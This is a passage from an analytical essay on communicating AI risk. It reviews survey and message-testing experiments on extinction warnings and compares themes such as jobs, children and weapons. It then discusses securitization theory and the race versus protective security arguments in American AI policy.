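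All of this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the articles, because Roniger assigned the articles at random but couldn't assign the feelings. People who were already worried about AI probably felt more fear while reading and also supported regulation more, so the two would be correlated even if fear had no effect on support. A better test would give half of the fear article's readers an extra paragraph explaining how an agency would work and why similar agencies have succeeded. If the table is roughly right, that paragraph should raise support for regulation while leaving perceived risk about the same. Roniger's mixed article came closest to this test, but it differed from the fear article in much more than one paragraph.

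Surveys give some separate evidence that people can see more risk in AI without being more supportive of regulating it. Roniger notes that Republicans see more risk in AI but are less supportive of regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of the relationships between survey answers about AI and European rules, found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought current policy was adequate. An article about how AI could kill everyone doesn't tell readers what the current rules are, so it does little to change whether they think those rules are adequate.

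The kind of fear may also matter. *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, a study of ten emotions and climate change, found that people who felt more fear at the time of the survey supported climate policy more, while people who felt more dread supported it less. Neither emotion predicted how much effort people put into a task that stood in for climate action. These are correlations, and the emotions weren't reactions to a message about the climate. But if the pattern holds for AI, a warning that fills people with dread could win less support than one that only frightens them.

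### How far a single message moves people's estimates

Several other studies asked people how likely AI is to cause human extinction, showed them something, and asked again. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes one that Alexia Georgiadis ran for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of these dangers. The study surveyed 500 American and Dutch people in December 2022, in ten groups of 50 that each saw one real media item. Three of the items were videos, featuring Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings. The others were articles from CNBC, Salon, Vox, the Washington Post and two Dutch newspapers.

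The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory also asked people, before and after, to list the events most likely to cause extinction. It counted someone as more aware if they mentioned AI only the second time or ranked it higher than before. On average, 40% of participants became more aware by this measure, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

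The 40% figure is much less impressive than it sounds. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction can put AI on a list of extinction threats simply by remembering the video. The scoring rule also counted people who moved AI down the list as unaffected, so random changes of mind could raise the figure but not lower it. The average estimate avoids this scoring problem because decreases pull it down. But without a comparison group that saw an unrelated video, it's impossible to tell how much of the 6.8-point rise in that average came from the content and how much from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

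The Observatory did not measure how long the change lasted. Otto cites previous research in which about half of such effects persisted, but that research tested other messages. The participants were also unusual. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid surveys. Peter Wildeford warned in a comment on the summary that its American users are well educated and liberal, and said that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

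In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried a simpler version of the same idea, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They asked roughly 500 Americans how likely very advanced AI is to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one short argument and answered the question again.

The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. About 65% of people kept their estimate the same, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. If the arguments had no effect and people who changed their answers were equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time. The Observatory's scoring rule would count the same data as increased awareness in 20% of people.

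The average change was much smaller than the Observatory's, and several differences between the studies could explain why. The arguments were shorter than an article or a video and had no famous speakers or pictures. People also started from a higher estimate, 24% on average, perhaps because they had heard more about the subject by 2024. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these explains the gap.

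Messages look far more persuasive when researchers ask people directly whether their minds were changed. In Wilson's pilot experiment, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These answers are easy to give, and they feel polite after reading a warning.

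### Counterarguments, answer formats and an argument about music

In Grace and Young's first, smaller round of surveys, more people surprisingly lowered their estimates of the risk than raised them after reading an argument that AI is dangerous. Estimates fell for 21 people, rose for 7 and stayed the same for 12. Many of those who lowered their estimates still said the argument was fairly compelling.

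The likely reason is that each argument came with a list of counterarguments. When Grace and Young removed the lists, more people went up than down. They didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed, and 40 people is a small sample. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt tests in which people hear only one side. In public debate, somebody nearly always answers a warning about extinction, and the answer may undo the warning's effect.

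The results also depended on how people recorded their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates from the start, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem normal. Those who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice. If the choice of buttons or slider affects the answer more than the argument does, most people probably don't have a settled probability, and a change of one or two points means very little.

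One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was introduced as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it only claimed that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. At raising people's estimates of the risk, it did worse than eight of the real arguments but better than the other two.

The arguments that raised estimates the most were about familiar human problems, such as people with bad goals, tools that can cause catastrophes, and change that happens too fast. Arguments about AI as a new and more capable species or as an agent with its own goals came next. Arguments that nobody understands how AI systems work, or that AI will have large effects, were among the weakest.

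The appeal to expert opinion performed worst of all, although campaigners use it very often. This may be because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on human extinction, when the average participant had already said 24%. The argument may well have persuaded participants who trusted the experts to lower their estimates. A version that quoted a more worried expert might do much better.

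This ranking is rough because each argument had only about 45 readers, so an argument could easily move several places by luck. The authors describe the exercise as a small and scrappy poll.

### Stories, statistics and video

Making a message concrete can also raise concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarizes an honours thesis in which Tabi Ward used short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

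Concern rose after both kinds of story, but significantly more after those about a single victim. Readers found these more vivid, which statistically explained the difference in concern. The experiment used several pairs of stories, so its result is less likely than Roniger's to be due to one badly written story. However, it measured only concern, so it doesn't show whether a vivid story changes which policies people want.

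The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only hypothetical one. The others came from news reports. This finding is useful to people who campaign on extinction, because extinction has no victims yet and an imagined victim may be persuasive enough. It also shows how easily vividness can mislead, because a story about a very unlikely disaster can be as vivid as one about a likely disaster.

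Otto reports that videos did better than articles by an average of 4.8 percentage points in the Observatory's study. But the videos and articles had different content, and probably different audiences, since all three videos were in English while three of the seven articles were in Dutch.

The CNN report seems to have been especially effective, and one reader of the summary attributed this to Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that most of the video is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that the CNBC article, which was mostly about Hawking, had unremarkable effects. Studies that use real media items often lead to such disagreements because each item combines a speaker, a format, a length and a set of claims.

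A cleaner test gives people the same content in different formats. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) did this with an international relations scenario, comparing an AI-generated video, a long text with pictures, a long text alone and a short text. The researchers expected the video to arouse the strongest emotions, but it did not. The scenario wasn't about AI risk, and a skilled filmmaker might do better than an AI video generator. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the video format alone makes a message more powerful.

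The Existential Risk Observatory repeated its study in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. *AI x-risk in the news* reports that the average estimate of extinction risk rose most, by 11 percentage points, after participants read an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that everyone on Earth will die if companies build superhuman AI. Another Time article, about uncontrollable AI, raised the average by about 4 points. This is further evidence against the idea that people shut out blunt talk of death, though each article had only 50 readers and the study again had no control group.

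### A talk to people who chose to attend

The most striking results come from an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what attendees thought before and after.

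The survey asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

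Chance is a poor explanation for these changes. Kestin and Soares calculate that the observed split between increases and decreases is 3,734 times more likely if people really did tend to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way. But this number doesn't say why people moved up. The measured change could include all of the following:

measured change = effect of the arguments + pressure to give the expected answer + any change from answering the same question twice

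A control group would help to separate these. Suppose 360 people had applied for 180 seats and a lottery had decided who got in. The organisers could then have surveyed everyone a week later and compared the winners' answers with the losers'. The losers would show how people's answers change without the talk, and the delay would weaken the pressure to agree with a speaker who is still in the room.

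Even that experiment would only measure the effect on people who wanted to come. Before the talk began, 93% of the matched participants already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. In an American poll from 2023 the figure was 70%, and among Harvard undergraduates in 2024 it was about 40%. To see why this matters, imagine a city in which 2% of people would choose to attend such a talk and would raise their estimates by 6 points. If everyone else would find the same talk absurd and lower their estimates by 1 point, the average effect on the city would be

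0.02 × 6 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.86 points

The talk would convince the people who came but backfire slightly if it were broadcast on television to everyone. These numbers are made up, and the effect on everyone else could just as well be positive. The survey can't show which is true, because it has no data on people who stayed at home.

Missing answers are a smaller problem. Forty people answered only the first survey, perhaps because they were unimpressed. To cancel out the rise among the other 89, they would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average, which seems unlikely.

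Kestin and Soares also found that people who knew less about the subject were more likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This makes sense, since the arguments were new only to the first group. But people reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds might have been more inclined to say they had known little beforehand. Newcomers may also be more willing to defer to the speaker.

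If newcomers react more strongly, older experiments may overstate the effect a warning would have now, because there are probably fewer newcomers left. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. In December 2022, when Georgiadis's participants answered her survey, 7% mentioned AI without prompting. The figure was 15% in April 2024, a few months before Grace and Young published their results, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory calls its method rough, and some participants clearly don't take the questions seriously, but the increase is steep. A campaign that repeats the same warning today will probably reach more people who have already heard it and either accepted or rejected it.

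## Extinction, weapons, jobs and children: which themes people find most compelling

Most of the experiments on tone concerned the danger that AI could destroy or disempower humanity. A campaigner could instead warn about jobs, children or weapons, hoping that the resulting rules would also make a catastrophe less likely. Americans found extinction the least compelling of the subjects tested in October 2025 by three organisations: the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI; the campaign agency Blue State; and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

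### The Seismic message test

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues tested 18 short messages they had written, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions online. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and people chose the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

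Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the closest theme to security in the test, did modestly. People were more likely to pick the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

The low score for mental health was largely due to one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero, because people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Scores for the messages about children varied least, so the exact wording is less of a risk for a campaigner who chooses that theme.

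Different groups preferred different themes:

- People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs.
- Messages about children did especially well with women, and they came second even among people without children.
- People aged 25 to 34 were the most receptive to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health.
- Weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

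Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Their abstract overstates this result by saying that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics". If the sample matched the adult population, it included only about 120 people aged 18 to 24, so that group's ranking could partly be due to chance.

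The researchers think people respond to dangers that feel concrete and immediate, but this only partly fits their ranking. Messages about weapons did better than those about inequality and poor mental health, even though many Americans live with these problems daily and almost none have lived through an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. Perhaps a weapon is easy to picture even for people who have never seen one used. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the scores for weapons, and that inflation and living costs raised those for jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a summary of American polling, similarly describes voters who see AI and the cost of living as a single threat. If these explanations are right, the ranking could change with the news.

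### How a MaxDiff score works

The method is MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

which runs from −1, if everyone always picks it as worst, to +1, if everyone always picks it as best. Each person in the Seismic test saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats. Each of the 18 messages therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person, and about 3,540 times in the whole sample. People choosing at random would pick a message as best a quarter of the time and as worst a quarter of the time, which gives a score of zero.

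The three messages in this table are invented.

| Message | Times shown | Picked best | Picked worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: most people quite like it | 3,540 | 1,240 | 640 | +0.17 |
| B: some love it and others hate it | 3,540 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 0 |
| C: hardly anyone notices it | 3,540 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Messages B and C get the same average score, but a group that needs a few thousand committed volunteers should choose B, and might even prefer it to A. Very few people ever attend a protest or call a politician, so a message that strongly motivates one person in twenty and irritates everyone else could produce more action than one that nearly everybody mildly likes.

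The scores are also purely relative. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the pluses and minuses cancel and the average across all 18 messages is zero. If all 18 became twice as persuasive, their scores could stay the same, and one theme would still come last.

With so many choices, the results depend little on which people took part. The margin of error for a single message is roughly 0.02 to 0.04, depending on how consistently each person chooses. The results depend much more on which messages the researchers wrote, because there were only three per theme. If the therapist message had scored −0.30, for example, it would have pulled the average for mental health down to −0.10 by itself. Three better sentences about extinction might have moved that theme up a place or two.

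Trippenbach and colleagues claim that a message's theme matters more than its tactic, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story. The small number of messages also weakens this claim. With three messages per theme, comparing tactics within a theme is little more than comparing individual sentences.

### Is extinction an ineffective theme?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their ranking doesn't establish this, because they had no control group that read nothing and didn't measure opinions before and after people read the messages. They learned which messages people call compelling when choosing between them, but a message can rank low and still change people's minds.

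Suppose jobs messages would raise support for regulation by six percentage points and extinction messages by five. If most people can tell which message moves them slightly more, they will pick jobs nearly every time, and extinction will get a strongly negative score even though it raises support almost as much.

A negative score means only that people found a message less compelling than the others on the list, so it isn't evidence that the message backfired. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that trying to build a popular movement around catastrophic risk could be counterproductive. That may be true for political reasons, but negative scores don't show it.

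Experiments with a control group are better evidence on this point. In one such experiment, by Roniger, all three articles raised support for a federal regulator, which suggests that messages about catastrophe can work. But she didn't compare extinction with jobs or children, so those themes might have raised support more.

People are also poor judges of what will move them. In the poll by Grace and Young, people rated the decoy argument about AI and music third most compelling. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a climate experiment that found a similar problem. People said gentle and polite messages would motivate them, but when the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent ones that told people what to do did better. The experiment tested tone and images rather than themes, but a MaxDiff survey relies on people knowing what will move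 them.

There is still a good argument for taking the Seismic ranking seriously, because it may be a reasonable guide to which headlines people would stop for. People in an experiment read whatever the researcher gives them, but people scrolling through their phones skip what doesn't interest them, so even a very persuasive article about extinction is of little use if nobody starts reading it. A field test that counted clicks would be a better guide.

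Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest psychological reasons why extinction should do badly. Besides terror management theory and the difficulty of relating to remote dangers, they cite exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years, but most people intuitively expect something closer to growth by a steady amount. Forecasts of runaway AI progress may therefore sound absurd even to people who would accept each step of the reasoning. This is plausible, but MaxDiff doesn't record why people pass over a message. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI, and they call for controlled studies.

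They also argue that years of warnings about extinction have failed to increase public concern. Surveys conflict on this. Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60%, and cite the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey among their sources. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder, says a five-country Seismic survey found that such concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The Existential Risk Observatory found a steep rise in the share of Americans who name AI, without prompting, as a likely cause of extinction. Differences in wording may explain some of this, but it is hard to base an argument on a trend whose direction is unclear.

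### Other comparisons of themes

A trial in Britain came closer to measuring what people do. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran an experiment with 3,467 adults, having published its plans before collecting the data. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, participants read about AI harms, and the lab then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

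The lab's earlier funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a plan to present each group with a different harm and record real actions, such as signing a petition. If the trial followed that plan, people reacted to one theme instead of choosing between several, which avoids the main weakness of the Seismic test. The trial is the best evidence so far that extinction is a weak theme for getting the public to act.

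An index can exaggerate differences, though. The top score of 100 suggests that the lab measured the other themes against the best one. For example, 25% of people might sign a petition without reading anything, 30% after reading about the environment, and 25.7% after reading about extinction. If the index counts each theme's gain as a percentage of the largest gain, these two themes would score 100 and 14, although their signing rates differ by only 4.3 percentage points. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show how much the choice of theme mattered.

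A ranking covers only the themes that researchers include. Environmental harm easily ranked first in Britain, but Seismic had no messages about the environment. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top by a clear margin when the research group Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 AI concerns, but none of these was among Seismic's six themes. That study measured how worried people were, not how compelling they found a message or whether they acted on it.

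How well the jobs theme performs depends on the measure. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, slightly fewer people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs (57%) than about its effect on relationships (60%). Yet jobs won the American message test, and in Britain they scored well above relationships but far below the environment. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about their work but rarely saw a threat to it as a reason for political action. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. This fits the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which a warning about job losses made people want politicians to intervene but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition. A campaign about jobs may therefore win agreement more easily than it recruits activists.

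The LessWrong essay argues that events outside surveys confirm the British result. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, with about 300 people. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This is not a fair test of themes, because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march. The townspeople also had a specific decision to influence and a good chance of winning, known as response efficacy in the extended parallel process model. A local campaign against an AI company's plans might succeed whatever harm it emphasised, and a march about electricity bills might fail if it had no clear demand.

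The structure of a message may matter as well as its theme. *UK Compass*, a British survey that tested five policy messages, found that the strongest ones named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. Messages on any theme, including extinction and jobs, can include or omit these elements, so researchers who want to compare themes fairly need to give each message the same structure.

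### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics also object that extinction warnings could draw attention to a speculative future catastrophe and away from harms that AI is already causing. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this argument in *Scientific American* in 2023, and *Nature* published an editorial that year urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Critics often add that the distraction suits technology companies, since a debate about hypothetical machines puts less pressure on the products they sell now.

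Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether hearing about existential risk draws people's attention away from the harms AI is already causing. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. Study 1 included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 4,800 Americans in June.

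Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits. Another group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

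The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If none of these were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce three or four "significant" results by chance, so the researchers also report adjusted p-values, which are a stricter test.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
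| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
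| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Headlines saying that AI might end humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If anything, they also made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI can cause immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for those harms are positive, and one of the six remains clearly significant after adjustment. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, most of the estimates should have been negative.

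The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses significance after adjustment. Study 3, which was meant partly to check such results, found a small rise instead. If the two estimates are about equally precise, which is compatible with the printed p-values, their simple average is a fall of about 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.05. A small distraction effect on this measure is therefore still possible.

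However, the impact question may not have measured what it was supposed to. People rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones. Taken literally, this means they think a catastrophe for humanity would be no more significant than biased software or misinformation. Perhaps they mixed up how bad an outcome would be with how seriously they take it.

People in every group in Study 3 thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is consistent with extinction coming last in the message tests. The experiments took place before the wave of news in August 2025 about teenage suicides linked to chatbots, so the gap may have changed since.

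Clearer Thinking found that a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in answers about its 16 AI issues. People who worry a lot about one danger from AI tend to worry about the others, which helps explain why one worry doesn't replace another. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if many people have a general opinion about whether AI is dangerous and base their specific answers on it.

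### What the distraction experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi tested the most psychological version of the distraction claim, that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about harms such as biased hiring software. Many critics are more concerned about newspapers, parliaments and research budgets, where space and money are limited. A reader can worry about both problems, but an editor with room for one AI story has to choose which to cover.

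Suppose a newspaper publishes ten stories about AI a month, and goes from one about extinction and nine about present harms to five of each. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that the extra extinction stories won't directly make readers less worried about present harms. But readers will see four fewer stories about those harms, and may never hear of some of them. The experiments compared people who read extinction headlines with people who read no headlines. For the newspaper, the relevant comparison is between extinction headlines and the present-harm headlines they replace.

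The main results also come from rating scales, which let people give every item the same high score. Distraction concerns which problems people prioritize, so a stricter test would randomly assign people to read different headlines and then make them choose which AI problem the government should tackle first. MaxDiff would suit this well because it requires people to pick the most and least important items from a list.

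To test effects on political attention, researchers could instead count how much time legislators spend on each danger before and after a prominent warning, or compare what regulators fund. Everything in the table is compatible with extinction warnings displacing work on discrimination, but also with the warnings bringing new politicians to the subject who then work on both.

Search data weakly suggests that public attention to different AI dangers can grow together. Trippenbach and colleagues show that searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025 along with a much larger jump in searches for "AI suicide", and they attribute the smaller rise to the larger one. If they are right, a present harm drew attention to a distant one. The same may not happen in parliaments, because the hours in a session are limited and the number of searches is not.

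### From jobs and children to catastrophe

If campaigners who worry about extinction follow Seismic's advice, the attention they draw to jobs and children could distract from catastrophic risk instead of helping to reduce it.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and that governments could later use the same measures against larger dangers. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. The LessWrong essay gives a British example. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram, led to campaigning that helped produce the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content she saw.

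Both sources admit the link is unproven. A campaign about chatbots and children could end with an age limit, which would not stop an AI system from helping someone build a weapon. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that such symbolic measures might even satisfy the public and end pressure for further action.

The risk probably differs between the two winning themes, jobs and children. The obvious remedies for lost jobs are retraining, benefits and taxes, none of which makes AI systems safer. Protecting children from a manipulative chatbot requires testing how it behaves and holding the company responsible, which is closer to what people worried about catastrophe want. Children may therefore be the more useful theme for them, even though jobs scored higher.

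Researchers could test this cheaply by giving separate groups a message about jobs, children or extinction, giving a control group nothing to read, and then asking everyone about the same policies, from age limits to mandatory testing of the most powerful systems. Campaigners may not have to pick one theme. The storyline that worked in Engagious's focus groups began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to emerging problems and ended with catastrophe.

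## How an issue becomes a security matter, and how this happened to AI

Messages about jobs and children present AI as an industry that needs rules, like food or cars. People who make security arguments go further and say AI should take priority over ordinary political business because the safety of the whole nation depends on it. Politicians and AI companies now often talk about AI this way, but they disagree about what the danger is, and so about whether the remedy is more rules or fewer.

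### Securitization theory

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how an issue becomes a security matter, a process they called securitization.

1. A speaker, usually one with some authority, declares that something threatens the existence of something the audience values, such as the state or a way of life.
2. The audience accepts this. Until it does, the speaker has only made an attempt.
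3. Measures outside normal politics become acceptable, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of ordinary rules.

In this theory, an "existential threat" is a threat to the existence of whatever the speaker wants to protect, such as a government or a culture. It does not have to be a threat to humanity, which is what "existential risk" means in discussions of AI.

According to the theory, the size of a danger doesn't determine whether it becomes a security matter. Andrej Zwitter and de Wilde point out that traffic accidents kill about 150,000 people a year across 56 countries, while terrorists killed an average of 5,312 people a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Yet governments leave traffic to ordinary law and give terrorism top priority. Securitized threats can still be real. Even if an asteroid were heading for Earth, somebody would have to persuade governments to act.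 The theory explains why some dangers get emergency treatment but doesn't provide a way to judge which ones deserve it.

The audience for a security argument can be a few officials rather than the public. Their agreement is enough to ban the export of an AI model, whereas a new law requires a majority of legislators. A security argument can therefore change policy without changing public opinion.

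Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, write as if AI has already become a security matter in the European Union, the United States and China. That seems too strong for Europe. In their own analysis of official texts, the most influential terms in the European ones included "conformity assessment" and "quality management", which come from ordinary product law. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that commercial AI tends to resist securitization because abstract talk of threats clashes with people's concrete experience of the technology. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may find it hard to think of AI as a weapon.

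### Two threats, opposite remedies

The protective security argument and the race argument both fit the theory, but they fill in its parts differently.

| | Protective security argument | Race argument |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | People who attack with AI, or AI systems that escape control | A rival country that builds the most powerful AI first |
| What needs protection | Lives, hospitals, power grids and, in some versions, humanity | The nation's power and its political system |
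| Who is in the way | Developers who release dangerous systems | Regulators who slow developers down |
| Measures it justifies | Compulsory tests, limits on release, bans | Fewer safety rules, a block on state laws, faster construction |

Senator Bernie Sanders has taken the protective argument nearly as far as it can go. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes a bill that he and a Texas colleague proposed to ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties like those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The race argument has also been used to support a drastic proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without it America would lose the AI arms race to China. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it did not become law.

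The Trump administration has also restricted American developers directly. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people the president listens to, in which the government's own AI testers had little influence. It's hard to tell how much of the motive was security, but the way the decision was made departed from normal politics.

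Some measures suit both arguments. Guarding AI models against theft keeps them away from criminals and from China, and it need not slow their developers much. The conflict begins when a safety rule takes time to follow. Whether dropping such a rule makes a country safer depends on a simple sum:

net gain in security = (months gained × value of each month's lead) − harm the rule would have prevented

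Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes every part of this calculation. He argues that well-designed rules cause little delay because they reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. He thinks a lead is worth little because rivals soon catch up, and says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He expects the harm to be large, from cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term to biological weapons and uncontrollable AI later.

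His case is good but not conclusive. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. A short lead could also matter a great deal if advanced AI speeds up the development of its successors, since the leader might then pull away. But that speedup would also make a loss of control more likely to be disastrous.

Fear of a rival did not stop Americans from setting safety limits in the Cold War either. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe how Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped establish the analysis of acceptable risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate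 the risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of taking over that decision and using both an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify doing so.

### How AI companies use the race argument

Companies that would have to obey new AI rules have an obvious interest in the race argument. In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan, and Abiri quotes what the companies sent in:

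- OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. It said state AI rules could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.
- Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle, and asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models.
- Amazon said that open markets and "technological dynamism" would best serve national security.
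- Anthropic supported the goal of American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

Anthropic's last request belongs to the protective argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already combined that argument with the one about adversaries in testimony to the Senate in 2023. He warned that AI posed extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two or three years, but that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. This position is coherent for someone who thinks that AI is dangerous in anyone's hands and more dangerous in a dictator's. It doesn't settle how much delay to accept for the sake of testing, which is what the two sides mostly disagree about.

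Technology companies used the race argument before chatbots became popular. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A self-interested argument can still be true, but when a company says a particular rule would help China, it's worth asking how many months the rule would delay the company's work.

Politicians in both parties accept that America is in an AI race with China. President Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and he also called for safeguards. According to Abiri, Republicans tend to warn against regulatory overreach, while Democrats say that well-designed guardrails would help America lead. Believing in the race therefore leads someone to want fewer rules only if they also believe the rules would slow America down.

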